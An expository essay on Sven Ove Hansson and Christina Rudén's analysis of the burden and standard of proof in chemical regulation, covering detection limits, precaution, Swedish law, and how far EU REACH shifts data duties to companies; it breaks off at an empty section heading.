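# Sven Ove Hansson and Christina Rudén on chemical regulation and the burden of proof

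## What does it mean to reverse the burden of proof for chemicals?

The party that bears the burden of proof on a disputed question must supply evidence, and loses if the evidence falls short. In chemical regulation, the question is usually whether a substance is safe enough to sell. Traditionally the state bore the burden, so a company could sell a solvent or a flame retardant until an authority showed that it did harm. Reversing the burden means that the producer must show that the product is safe enough. The EU regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH), in force since 1 June 2007, is often described as such a reversal.

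Two Swedish researchers, Sven Ove Hansson and Christina Rudén, have spent years studying whether such a reversal is possible and how far REACH achieves it. Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, first worked in logic, on how a rational person revises beliefs. By the mid-1990s he was also writing about what toxicological studies can detect, and his *List of Publications in English* (2016) includes a 1997 article, "Can we reverse the burden of proof?". Rudén is a toxicologist, now professor of regulatory toxicology and ecotoxicology at Stockholm University. According to her university page, *Christina Rudén*, she studies how EU chemicals law works, in particular how science is used in regulatory decisions. They were publishing together by 1999, worked for years in the same philosophy department at KTH, and took part in NewS, a Swedish research programme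 on new strategies for managing chemical risks.

Rudén's doctoral thesis, *From data to decision*, helps explain why a toxicologist would want to work with a philosopher. It compared 30 cancer risk assessments of the solvent trichloroethylene. The assessors disagreed about whether it causes cancer, and the growth of the evidence over time did not fully explain why. They used surprisingly different and incomplete sets of studies, and they interpreted the same studies differently. Even in the EU's classification process, where everyone had the same data, more than one classification was defensible. Some of these disputes were about policy, and more testing would not readily have settled them.

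### Data, defeat and the strength of evidence

People often use "burden of proof" to cover three different things: the duty to produce and pay for data, the risk of losing when the data are inconclusive, and how strong the evidence must be. Strictly, the burden covers only the first two. The third is the standard of proof, which applies to whichever side has to persuade. A law can change one of these without changing the others.

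Suppose a company sells 200 tonnes a year of an untested solvent for cleaning metal parts. The authority can ban the solvent only by proving that it is harmful, and must pay for the studies itself. The authority has no money for them, so the solvent stays on sale.

Parliament then makes the company pay for a 90-day study in rats. Three of the ten dosed rats develop liver damage, against one of the ten undosed rats. The difference could be due to the solvent or to chance. If four of the twenty rats were going to develop damage anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the dosed group about 29% of the time. The company has complied with the new law, but the solvent stays on sale because the authority still has to prove harm and this study does not prove it. The law has moved only the duty to supply data to the company, so the authority still loses when the data are inconclusive.

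If parliament instead allows the solvent on the market only when the company has shown it to be safe enough, the same rat study may well lead to its removal. This depends on the standard of proof. A lenient law might accept as proof of safety any study whose result could be due to chance, in which case this study would be enough to keep the solvent on the market. Passing would have been even easier with five rats in each group, because small studies miss more harmful effects. A law that required proof of no harm at all could keep even a harmless solvent off the market.

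The precautionary principle mainly concerns the standard of proof. It allows authorities to take protective action before science has proved a danger, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to test a chemical. *Role of the precautionary principle in the EU risk assessment process*, by De Bruijn, Hansen and Munn, looks at cases in which the EU had invoked the principle for industrial chemicals. The EU had done so mainly because the experts could not reach their "normal" level of certainty. These chemicals had already gone through an assessment, and a substance that nobody had studied would probably not have got that far.

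In *Precautionary defaults* (Sandin, Bengtsson et al., 2004), thirteen researchers, including Hansson and Rudén, proposed another way to handle missing data. When evidence about a substance is missing, rules would default to cautious or pessimistic assumptions until adequate information replaced them. If the default for the invented solvent were "toxic to the liver", the company would lose by staying ignorant and would have a reason to test. The group also insisted that this kind of precaution needs more science, since somebody has to work out which pessimistic assumptions are reasonable.

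### EU law before REACH

The law that REACH replaced gave companies the opposite incentive for most of the chemicals they sold. It divided chemicals by date, as Čihák (2009) explains in *REACH*. The more than 100,000 substances that companies reported as being on the market between January 1971 and 18 September 1981 counted as "existing", and any later ones were "new". Producers had to test new substances, which eventually numbered about 3,800, before selling them, but they didn't have to do this for existing ones, which made up over 99% of the volume in trade.

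The burden of proof already lay partly with producers, but only for a small share of the market. Treating new and old substances differently also discouraged replacement, because a company with a new and possibly safer solvent had to pay for tests that had never been required for the old one. Čihák reports a general view that the cost of notifying new substances stifled innovation.

For existing substances, authorities had to assess the risk themselves. Risk depends on both hazard, which is a substance's capacity to do harm, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or nature. The invented solvent is equally hazardous in a sealed machine and in an open tray, but the worker at the tray runs the greater risk. Authorities therefore needed to know where a chemical goes as well as what it does, and the companies that made and used it usually knew more about where it went.

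A 1993 regulation set up a risk assessment programme, but progress was slow. By 2008, authorities had taken 118 substances through most of the process and fully dealt with only 56, fewer than four a year. Čihák puts the number of substances on the EU market in quantities above one tonne at about 30,000, which would have taken some 8,000 years at that pace. This calculation is crude because many of the substances may never have needed a full assessment, but for most of them nobody could tell whether they did. *Priority setting strategies for regulatory testing of industrial chemicals*, a 2007 KTH thesis, estimated that 70,000 industrial chemicals were on the European market and that most lacked the information for a reasonably complete risk assessment.

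In *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, Rudén and Hansson (2009) point out that the EU's rules on classification and warning labels treat a substance that has never been tested as having low or no toxicity, just like one that has passed its tests. An untested chemical therefore gets the most favourable classification by default, and they note that REACH did not change this.

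### Sweden's earlier reversal

Sweden had taken a different approach decades earlier. Michanek (2007), in *The Precautionary Principle in Sweden*, traces it to a 1941 amendment that required a licence for significant new discharges of industrial waste water. The Environmental Protection Act of 1969 extended the licensing requirement to almost every kind of pollution from industrial sites. Sand (1972), in *Legal Systems for Environment Protection*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a general licensing requirement for all potentially harmful activities, but observed that most decisions were already moving from the formal licensing procedure to a quicker one for exemptions.

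Under the government bill behind the 1969 Act, uncertainty about a substance "shall not strike against the public" and should fall on whoever released it. A factory operator had to show that there was no risk only after an authority, a neighbour or an environmental organisation had produced some scientific material that gave a "well-founded reason to assume" danger. The rule had some effect in practice. Michanek reports several cases in which an application failed entirely because the operator's assessment was not good enough.

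It also had limits, as the case of the Rönnskär metal works in northern Sweden shows. The plant accounted for more than half of the country's total discharges of some pollutants, but several years of monitoring had registered no severe damage to marine life nearby. Citing the operator's burden of proof, the licensing board nevertheless concluded that the plant was likely to cause significant damage, which was a ground for prohibition under the Act. The government let the plant continue in 1975, under gradually stricter conditions, because of the jobs at stake. It could do so because the Act allowed strong public interests to outweigh the risk.

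In 1973, a further act extended the approach from factories to chemical products. Once authorities had good reason to suspect a risk, the producer had to disprove the suspicion as far as current science allowed, or the authorities would treat the product as hazardous. This fully reversed the burden of proof, since the producer had to provide the data and bear the consequences of not having them, but the reversal applied only once there was good reason for suspicion.

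The Swedish rules never settled the standard of proof. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sweden Leads Ban on Toxins* (2005), Bo Walstrom of the Swedish Chemicals Inspectorate described a strict standard, under which industry had to rebut a suspicion beyond reasonable doubt. Michanek reviewed the statutes, the preparatory works and the few relevant judgments on industrial pollution. He found no fixed standard and thought it probably varied from case to case. His account seems the safer guide to what the law on industrial sites required, regardless of what officials asked of producers in practice.

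This vagueness led Sweden's Supreme Court to reject a permit condition in May 2006. The condition, which an appeal court had approved in 2004, would have barred a plant from using chemicals without "documented knowledge" of their toxicity, their breakdown in nature and their build-up in living things. The Supreme Court agreed with the purpose, but breaking a permit condition was a crime, and the operator could not tell from the wording how much knowledge would be enough.

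### The four parts of REACH

Stucki, Barton-Maclaren and colleagues (2022) write in *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* that REACH moved the burden of proof on risk assessment from authorities to companies, and Čihák describes REACH's aim in much the same way. This description is more accurate for some parts of REACH than for others.

Registration is the part that affects most companies. Anyone who makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year in the EU must submit a dossier on it to the European Chemicals Agency, with more data at higher tonnages. Without registration, the company may not make or import the substance in such quantities, hence the slogan "no data, no market". The same rule applies, at least in principle, to new and existing substances, although companies had until as late as 2018 to register existing ones. Registration requires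 companies to supply data, but the agency does not have to agree that a substance is safe before they sell it. Black (2008), in *Chemical Reaction*, quotes a description of REACH that fits registration well, in which industry manages the risk and has to "put on paper" what it knows.

Evaluation means checking those documents. The agency may examine whether a dossier meets the requirements, and it reviews companies' proposals for tests, partly to prevent needless animal experiments. National authorities can also choose a substance that concerns them and investigate it more broadly.

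Authorisation comes closer to licensing, which forbids a product or activity until an authority has approved it. It applies to "substances of very high concern", which include chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and chemicals that persist in nature and accumulate in living things. Once such a substance is on the authorisation list and its deadline has passed, a company needs permission for each use. For substances with no known safe dose, the company has to argue that the benefits to society justify the use and that no suitable alternative exists, and it must stop the use if permission is refused.

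That puts the risk of losing on the company, but only after the authorities have identified the substance as one of very high concern and then put it on the list. The Swedish acts had a threshold too, but a well-founded suspicion was enough to meet it. REACH generally requires the authorities to establish a particular hazardous property, or a concern of equal weight.

Finally, restriction lets the EU limit or ban a substance that poses an unacceptable risk. For restrictions, the authorities have the burden of proof, much as they did before 2007.

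The invented solvent, with its ambiguous rat study, would get through registration without much trouble. The company would report the liver damage, explain why it attributed it to chance, and go on selling. An authority that disagreed could ask for more tests at the company's expense. If those were also inconclusive, the authority would have to show either an unacceptable risk, to restrict the solvent, or that the solvent belonged among the substances of very high concern. The company would have to win an argument to keep its market only in the second case, after the solvent was listed.

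## Can anyone prove that a chemical is harmless?

No study can rule out every possible harm from a chemical, and people on opposite sides of the argument accept this. RACHEL's *Shifting the Burden of Proof*, an issue of an American environmental newsletter, called for new chemicals to count as harmful until thorough tests had covered every known kind of harm. It conceded that even this would not prove them safe, because people keep discovering new kinds of harm. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2000), Hathcock, a vice president of a trade association for makers of food supplements, called proof of the "absence of harm" an impossible demand. A producer can hope to show only that any harm is probably smaller than some limit, and that limit is often much higher than people expect.

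Hansson wrote a report on this problem, *The Burden of Proof in Toxicology*, for the Swedish chemicals authority in 1991, and an article, "The Detection Level", in 1995. His 1997 article on reversing the burden of proof appeared in *Toxicology Letters*, and the next volume included his reply to two professors, Purchase and Gelbke. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), a talk at a Swedish environment ministry conference, Hansson gave a simple example of why scientists can look for a serious risk and fail to find it.

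### Five victims among a thousand people

Suppose three groups of 1,000 people are each exposed to a different substance, and each substance causes cancer in five people in its group. Substance A causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise. Substance B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, and substance C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%.

| Substance | Cases expected without exposure | Cases expected with exposure | Typical chance variation (one standard deviation) | Probability of at least that many cases by chance |
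|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0 | 5 | about 0 | close to 0 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 3.1 cases | about 8% |
| C | 100 | 105 | 9.5 cases | about 32% |

Doctors can identify individual victims of A, since hardly anyone would have had the disease without it. With B, they know that roughly ten of the 15 patients would have fallen ill anyway, but not which ten. With C, they cannot even tell that there were extra cases, because five more cases fall within a variation of nine or ten.

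With 1,000 people, B's effect isn't distinguishable from random variation by the usual criterion, although Hansson describes it as clearly distinguishable. That criterion accepts a result only if chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Even the 8% assumes that the investigators know the normal leukaemia rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from 1,000 unexposed people, ten of whom had leukaemia, chance would put at least 15 of the combined 25 cases in the exposed group about 21% of the time.

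A bigger study would help. With a known background rate, investigators would need about 2,800 exposed people for an 80% chance of detecting B's effect, but about 23,000 for C's. So the example is slightly wrong about B, but it is right that the same number of victims can be obvious or go undetected, depending on how common the disease already is.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) calls it untenable to conclude, as some people do, that an effect nobody can detect is nobody's concern. If someone pours a little hot water into a lake, he points out, no thermometer will register the change, but we know from elementary physics that the lake is warmer. The Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation-safety specialists, came close to the position he rejects in 1996. It advised against numerical risk estimates for people who had received less than 5 rem of radiation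 in a year, or 10 rem over a lifetime, above natural background, and described zero health effects as the most likely outcome.

*The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (Hansson 1999) had already connected the issue to the philosopher Derek Parfit's list of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The fifth mistake is to think that imperceptible effects on people cannot make an act wrong. Substance C is harder to dismiss than most cases philosophers discuss under this heading, because its five victims notice that they have lung cancer and only the cause is hidden.

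### How much harm can go unnoticed

Hansson uses a rule of thumb to estimate how large a risk can go undetected. Epidemiological studies, which compare disease rates between groups of people, reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about 10% of the normal rate. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as coronary disease or lung cancer is very roughly 10%. A tenth of that is 1%, so a chemical could kill up to one in a hundred exposed people through such a disease, and even the most sensitive studies might miss it.

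He then compares this with the risks that people usually treat as minor. The most common proposals for a limit of concern are one death in 100,000 or one in a million, and he found hardly any above one in 10,000. A risk of one in a hundred is 100 to 10,000 times larger than these limits. If a million people are exposed, as many as 10,000 deaths could go undetected, while the usual limits would allow between one and 100.

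These figures are rough. The gap is smaller for rare diseases. Substance A, for example, kills one person in 200 and would be easy to detect. The rule of thumb also assumes a large study. Substance B raised the leukaemia rate by half, far more than 10%, but 1,000 people were too few to detect the increase.

Animal studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that a substance harms each animal with probability *p*. The chance that a study of *n* animals finds no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tumour-free rats, and researchers would still have to argue that people respond as rats do.

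The study of the invented solvent was much weaker because it had only ten rats in each group. If the solvent tripled the rate of liver damage from 10% to 30%, a study of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in seven. With 50 rats in each group, it would do so roughly three times in four.

Toxicologists have nevertheless often summarised such studies with a "no-observed-effect level", the highest dose at which they found no significant effect. *Statistical Inconsistencies in the Use of No-Observed-Effect Levels in Toxicity Testing* (1981) explains that a study may find no effect because the dose is safe or because the test is insensitive, and the result doesn't show which. The measure also rewards poor work, since smaller studies tend to give higher "no-effect" doses. Crane and Newman's *What Level of Effect Is a No Observed Effect?* (2000) notes heavy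 criticism of the equivalent measure in environmental testing, partly because it is a poor guide to safe concentrations.

Hansson (2002), in *Replacing the no‐effect level (NOEL) with bounded effect levels (OBEL and LEBEL)*, proposed reporting the largest effect that the data cannot rule out. This "observed bounded effect level" is above zero even when a study finds no effect, and it falls as the number of exposed subjects rises. For the 50 healthy rats, a report would give an upper limit of about 6% where it might otherwise say "no effect". A second measure, the LEBEL, scales that limit down in proportion to the dose. Either measure gives a company that wants to show its product is safe a reason to pay for a larger study.

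All of this concerns harms that somebody has thought to look for. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines a genetically altered earthworm that would eventually replace the common one. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release it even after tests had settled every specific worry, such as erosion or disease, because it might have other effects that nobody had thought of.

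Hansson doesn't want this argument to work against everything, since almost any decision could conceivably lead to disaster. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but scientists might never have discovered this if they had heeded the warning and stopped experimenting. Hansson would take unknown dangers more seriously when one option is much more uncertain than the other, when the thing is new, when its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem. He offers these criteria only as aids to judgement. They give much more reason to worry about a long-lived chemical that spreads worldwide than about a short-lived one in a sealed machine.

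### Two ways to close the gap

Hansson suggests two ways to deal with risks that are too small to detect but too large to ignore. Scientists can study how a substance acts in the body and infer effects they cannot observe directly. Regulators can also use uncertainty factors, which set the permitted dose well below the lowest dose that seems harmful, or below the highest dose that seems harmless.

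A common practice is to divide the apparently harmless dose from an animal study by 100, which combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another ten for differences among people. If risk is proportional to dose, this reduces the 6% limit from the 50-rat study to about six in 10,000. That is still six times the highest limit of concern that Hansson mentions and 600 times the strictest. This also uses the whole factor of 100 to compensate for the weakness of the study, leaving nothing for the differences it was supposed to cover.

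If the body can fully repair the damage from small doses, however, the true risk at a hundredth of the dose might be zero, and the factor would be more than enough. Regulators can tell which case applies only if they know the mechanism, so the two methods work better together, as Hansson argues. Past practice suggests that regulators have more often been too lenient than too strict. According to a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, nearly all exposure limits for hazardous agents have come down over time, as new evidence showed harm at lower levels than people had thought possible.

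### Evidence for a textbook and evidence for a decision

If studies miss so much, regulators will sometimes have to act on evidence that scientists would not accept as proof. Hansson begins his justification with what he calls the scientific corpus, which is roughly the set of statements that a sufficiently detailed textbook could make today without reservation. Anyone who wants to add a claim to it has to supply convincing evidence. He thinks this strictness is right because other scientists will build on the claim, and a false one could mislead them for years.

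Policy usually draws on the corpus, and for most purposes it should. But suppose several studies suggest, but don't quite prove, that a solvent damages the liver. The claim cannot enter the corpus yet. Hansson argues that the evidence may still be strong enough to justify changing how factories use the solvent, and that there should be a direct route from data to policy for such cases. Scientists would assess the evidence much as they do for the corpus, but policymakers would choose the standard of proof according to what is at stake.

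People routinely want more certainty when a mistake would be more serious. Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He has no new evidence at that point, but a mistake would now kill him.

Hansson himself raises a difficulty that he calls a "proliferation problem". Toxicologists interpret their results using biochemistry and other basic science, which developed under the strict standard. If their main aim is to avoid missing a toxic effect, they should also take seriously the ways the body might turn a substance into something harmful, including those that biochemists have not proved. Doing this consistently would mean reassessing far more findings than any scientist could manage. Hansson thinks that partial adjustments are possible, but that nobody can rebuild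 all of science around a different standard of proof.

### Is precaution unscientific?

Critics have often said that acting before there is proof means abandoning science. Hansson, Rudén and three colleagues from KTH answered this charge in a 2002 paper. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two meanings of "unscientific". A claim can contradict science, as creationism does, or it can go beyond what science alone can establish, as a judgement about beauty does. The precautionary principle is unscientific only in the second sense, and so is every other rule for making decisions, including the rule that a government should wait for full proof before it acts.

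Hansson and Rudén respond similarly to the charge that the principle is merely a value judgement. Researchers usually worry more about false positives (seeing an effect that isn't there) than false negatives (missing a real one). But for someone deciding whether to allow a chemical, a false negative that makes a highly toxic substance seem harmless may be the worse mistake. They write that it would be a strange coincidence if scientific acceptance and practical action always required exactly the same amount of evidence.

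Sandin and colleagues largely agree with critics that the precautionary principle is vague. A usable version has to specify which threats it covers, how much evidence triggers it, what action follows, and whether that action is compulsory or only permitted. Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation was one of the few texts to address how much evidence is needed, though its test was only a "reasonable scientific foundation" for suspicion. Sandin and colleagues also accept that precaution against one danger can create another, as when a pesticide ban leads to crop failure. They reply that decision-makers should apply the principle to their own precautionary measures.

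The fifth charge is that the principle would forbid anything that could conceivably do harm. Their example is an imaginary food colouring with a one in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of causing cancer over a lifetime. They reply that precaution requires some evidence of danger, and that its supporters can ignore risks below a chosen minimum. This seems right, although a lot depends on how one chooses the minimum. Some writers would ignore any risk that scientists cannot detect, which on Hansson's figures could mean ignoring a chemical that kills one person in a hundred.

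Hansson has since used vaccines to illustrate the point about evidence. Nobody can prove that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine will never contribute to autism in any child. Nobody can prove this of skipping ropes or strawberries either, and the vaccine, unlike them, has been through competent epidemiological studies, which found no connection. Under a reversed burden of proof, anti-vaccination campaigners would always win if the vaccine's defenders had to show with certainty that it was harmless, but not if they only had to show that there was no specific evidence of danger.

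Some toxicologists have proposed a stricter standard for proving harm, which they called "evidence-based toxicology". Under this standard, only evidence from humans can establish a risk to humans. Rudén and Hansson rejected the proposal because it would place a heavy burden of proof on anyone trying to reduce exposure. They also thought the comparison with evidence-based medicine was mistaken. Medicine has strict criteria for showing that a treatment works, which keep drugs with weak evidence out of use. Applying the same criteria to proof of harm would keep suspect chemicals in use.

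The detection limits strengthen their case. Waiting for human evidence means waiting until people have been exposed, often for decades, and even then a study may miss a risk of one in a hundred. Rudén and Hansson added that people with long involvement in the tobacco industry had promoted the idea. The tobacco connection is a reason to examine the idea carefully, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong, and their other objections don't depend on it.

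### How regulators treat reassuring and alarming studies

In practice, regulators seem to judge evidence of harm more strictly than evidence of safety. Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, examined four European and American cases from the late 1980s to the 2010s: a group of fungicides, a genetically modified maize, the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate.

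The figures for aspartame come from an earlier count by Millstone and a colleague. They concluded that a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel had treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that found no harm, but none of the 73 that suggested harm. EFSA's representatives disputed this, saying the panel had rejected 27 of 78 reassuring studies and 16 of 37 alarming ones, which would be a much smaller difference. Millstone and his colleague are critics, but their count is easier to check because they published their classification of each study. EFSA's representatives gave only totals and had not answered a request for the list by 2025.

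Van Zwanenberg and colleagues looked at how a German federal agency assessed, on behalf of the EU in 2013, whether glyphosate damages genes. They found that the agency discounted 48 of the 49 studies that reported such damage but only three of the 60 that did not. For the studies published after 2000, it had copied the manufacturer's assessments word for word.

Numbers like these do not prove bias on their own, because academic studies follow the official test guidelines less often than companies' own tests do. All but one of the studies reporting genetic damage came from academic journals, while most of the reassuring ones were company tests. The evidence of bias is stronger where regulators treated the same weakness differently in different studies, or accepted a reassuring study with a worse weakness.

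In the fungicide case, for example, a British advisory committee considered a study of mice that had eaten a breakdown product of the fungicides. In one strain, liver tumours appeared in 88% of dosed males compared with 21% of undosed males, and in all of the dosed females but none of the undosed ones. The committee thought the chemical was an unlikely cause, because such tumours are common in mice. It then accepted without comment a study from the early 1950s that had found no significant effect of one of the fungicides in groups of ten rats. One undosed rat had developed tumours, so the result would have been significant only if at least six of the ten dosed rats had developed them. Even if the fungicide had raised the true tumour rate from 10% to 60%, a study of that size would have missed the increase about a third of the time.

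American regulators received similar criticism from their own advisers. Researchers had found that the toxin in the modified maize killed lacewings, insects that eat crop pests. In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisory panel complained that the agency had dismissed this work by standards it did not apply to other studies. One of the agency's objections was that insects not given the toxin had also died, but these deaths were no higher than in studies it had accepted.

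Van Zwanenberg and colleagues chose cases they already knew and do not present them as representative, so they cannot say how common the problem is. They consider it a policy choice, incautious but scientifically defensible, for a regulator to demand more evidence before calling a product unsafe than before calling it safe. Dismissing a study for a flaw while overlooking the same flaw in a study with more welcome results, however, is bad science. Hansson would presumably agree, since his direct route from data to policy changes how much evidence is enough but not how much weight each study gets.

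In Hansson's account, precaution affects how much evidence a decision requires. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues think it can and often should shape the scientific assessment itself, including which questions scientists ask and which evidence they include. Hansson's version is easier to defend against the charge of bending science to fit a policy. But his own proliferation problem makes it hard to keep precaution out of the assessment, because a toxicologist has to decide how seriously to take an unproven biochemical pathway long before a regulator receives the finished assessment.

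## How far did REACH shift the burden of proof?

Regulators can debate how to interpret a toxicity study only if someone has carried it out. In October 2009, two years after REACH came into force, Rudén and Hansson published an analysis of how many such studies the regulation would require from companies. The analysis appeared in print in *Environmental Health Perspectives* in 2010.

Hansson and Rudén compared two sets of EU rules. The annexes to REACH list the tests companies must do in each tonnage band, which depends on the yearly quantity per manufacturer or importer. The directive on classification and labelling sets out what evidence justifies calling a substance toxic and putting a warning on it. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to test, but it shows which studies a regulator would need. For example, classifying a substance as harmful to fertility in practice required a study of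 two generations of animals. If REACH did not require that study, a substance nobody had tested would carry no such warning, however harmful it was.

Rudén and Hansson treated the data needed for classification as the minimum for a meaningful assessment, and thought a good assessment would need much more. Their comparison covered only the data that REACH would oblige companies to produce. Companies also have to submit relevant studies they already hold, so some older substances were better documented than the comparison suggests.

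### What each tonnage band requires

REACH does not require companies to register substances they make in amounts below one tonne a year. Rudén and Hansson saw this as a political compromise, since a small amount of a very toxic substance can do more damage than a large amount of a mild one. The threshold applies to each company separately. Ten firms that each make 0.9 tonnes of the same substance can put nine tonnes on the market without registering it, while a single firm making all nine tonnes would have to register.

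Between one and ten tonnes, the requirements depend on whether the substance is new to the market. A new substance needs a basic set of tests, including tests for toxicity from a single swallowed dose, skin allergy, gene mutations in bacteria, and toxicity to algae and water fleas. An older substance needs these tests only if it has priority. Otherwise the company has to report only its physical and chemical properties, such as its boiling point and whether it burns, and doesn't have to provide any toxicity tests.

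An older substance gets priority if there are signs that it probably causes cancer, damages genes, harms reproduction, or persists and accumulates in nature. For a substance with widespread uses, such as in consumer products, signs of any classifiable harm are enough. These signs can come from computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2009, nobody had settled which models would count. Under the official guidance, industry would accept a model first and the authorities would evaluate it afterwards, case by case. Rudén and Hansson concluded that companies might test all the older substances in this band or none.

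This arrangement resembles Sweden's 1973 act, which required producers to disprove a suspicion once there was good reason for it. Under REACH, though, the company that would have to pay for the tests is also the first to judge whether there is reason for suspicion.

Every substance needs basic tests from ten tonnes upwards. The table shows when Rudén and Hansson expected the required data to be sufficient for classification.

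| Type of harm | Tonnes a year per company | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from a single dose | 10 | From 1 tonne for new and prioritised substances |
| Irritation of skin and eyes | 10 | None |
| Harm to life in water | 10 | From 1 tonne for new and prioritised substances |
| Damage from repeated doses over 28 days | 10 | Companies can waive the study below 100 tonnes |
| Harm to fertility or to the unborn | 100 | Companies can propose to leave out the studies |
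| Persistence and accumulation in nature | 100 | Companies can propose to leave out the studies |
| Cancer | 1,000 | Companies can propose to leave out the study |

The 28-day study matters a great deal for workers, such as someone who cleans metal parts and breathes in a little solvent every day. Without it, a regulator can classify a substance only for immediate effects. Below 100 tonnes, a company can waive the study on grounds such as low human exposure.

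In the two highest bands, the company proposes which of the additional tests to do, and the authorities have to approve the proposal. The company can ask to omit a test because of low exposure, results from similar substances, computer predictions, or several weak pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. Rudén and Hansson thought this flexibility would help avoid unnecessary tests but also made the outcome hard to predict.

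Damage to genes is hard to place in the table because REACH uses tiered testing for it. Companies start with cheap tests on bacteria or cells, and consider costlier animal studies only if the results are positive. Classification, however, requires evidence from animals or people. If the cheap tests miss a substance that damages genes, nobody will do the animal study that could have led to its classification.

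At 200 tonnes a year, the invented solvent would fall in the band that calls for a 90-day rat study and studies of reproduction, but not a cancer study. If four firms each sold 50 tonnes a year, the same amount would reach the market, but instead of the 90-day study REACH would list a 28-day study and a screening test for harm to reproduction, and the firms might be able to waive both.

### Why "no data, no market" had not been realised

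Taken literally, the slogan means that a company cannot sell a substance without data on it. Rudén and Hansson argued that REACH would let companies go on selling many substances without the minimum data needed to classify them. They thought the EU would begin to approach the principle only when substances made in quantities of one to ten tonnes had to meet roughly the requirements that applied starting at ten tonnes.

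Hansson and Rudén were also concerned that, by default, EU rules treated an untested substance like one that had passed its tests. Suppose a factory has to choose between two solvents. A 28-day study of one found kidney damage, so it carries a warning. Nobody has tested the other, so it carries none. A buyer who goes by the labels will choose the untested solvent, which may be the more dangerous of the two. Its seller has little reason to test it, because the only change a test could make to the label is to add a warning.

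The missing data also weakened authorisation, which applies only after authorities have identified a substance as one of very high concern. Rudén and Hansson pointed out that the data REACH requires are generally insufficient to reveal the properties that would identify a substance as such. The company therefore bears the burden of proof only after somebody has produced evidence that REACH often does not require.

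By autumn 2009, authorities had identified fewer than 20 such substances, while the International Chemical Secretariat, a Swedish environmental organisation, had published its own list of 356. The official list had grown to 253 entries by the end of 2025, according to *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), the consultancy CIRS Group's summary of a report by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Some entries cover groups of substances, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

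Rudén and Hansson's worry about the number of substances to assess proved exaggerated, but their analysis of the data requirements did not depend on it. The number seemed alarming in 2009 because officials had expected companies to register about 30,000 substances, and companies pre-registered some 145,000. Pre-registration was a preliminary notice that let a company keep selling an existing substance until its registration deadline, and most of these notices were never followed by a registration. The last deadline passed on 31 May 2018 with nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* These covered only about 21,500 substances, because several companies often register the same one.

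### What checks of the dossiers found

When a company registers a substance, ECHA first checks only that the dossier is complete, and its staff look at about a third of submissions by hand. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13,600 positive registration decisions for that year and 151 negative ones, a refusal rate of about 1%. The agency refuses a registration when information is missing or the company has not paid the fee. A dossier can pass this check even if it contains a poor argument for waiving a study instead of the study itself.

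Compliance checks examine whether a dossier's contents meet the legal requirements, and their results have been much worse. In 2016, the agency carried out 183 new checks and made 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). The agency tends to pick dossiers in which it expects important gaps, so this ratio of about nine requests to ten checks does not mean that nine in ten of all dossiers were deficient.

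More recent figures are somewhat better. According to CIRS Group, the agency evaluated over 10,000 dossiers from 2021 to 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information, between five and six per decision. One check usually covers several companies' registrations of the same substance, so the failure rate per check is higher than the 12% these totals suggest. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations in 2024. If that ratio held for all five years, the agency made roughly 1,600 checks, and about three-quarters of them led to a demand for more data. This estimate is crude because some decisions concern checks from earlier years.

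Most dossiers have never had such a check. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell puts the share checked between 2009 and 2024 at 23% of all registrations and 34% of those for 100 tonnes or more. The agency has also screened all the high-tonnage dossiers for substances that may need further action, but screening is quicker than a check. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) notes that dossiers have improved but that many substances still await full evaluation.

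REACH has clearly shifted the duty to produce data to companies, but a substance normally stays on the market while data are missing. When a check finds a gap, the company usually keeps its registration while it does the missing tests. If it ignores the agency's decision requiring them, the agency notifies the national authorities, who can enforce the decision.

Some companies don't register their substances at all. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers, describes 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. Inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and that 16% of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. The inspections were targeted, so the overall rate among imports may well be lower. EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, reports that when the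 inspections caught illegal products before customs release, authorities almost always turned them away or let them in only after corrections.

### How companies judge their own evidence

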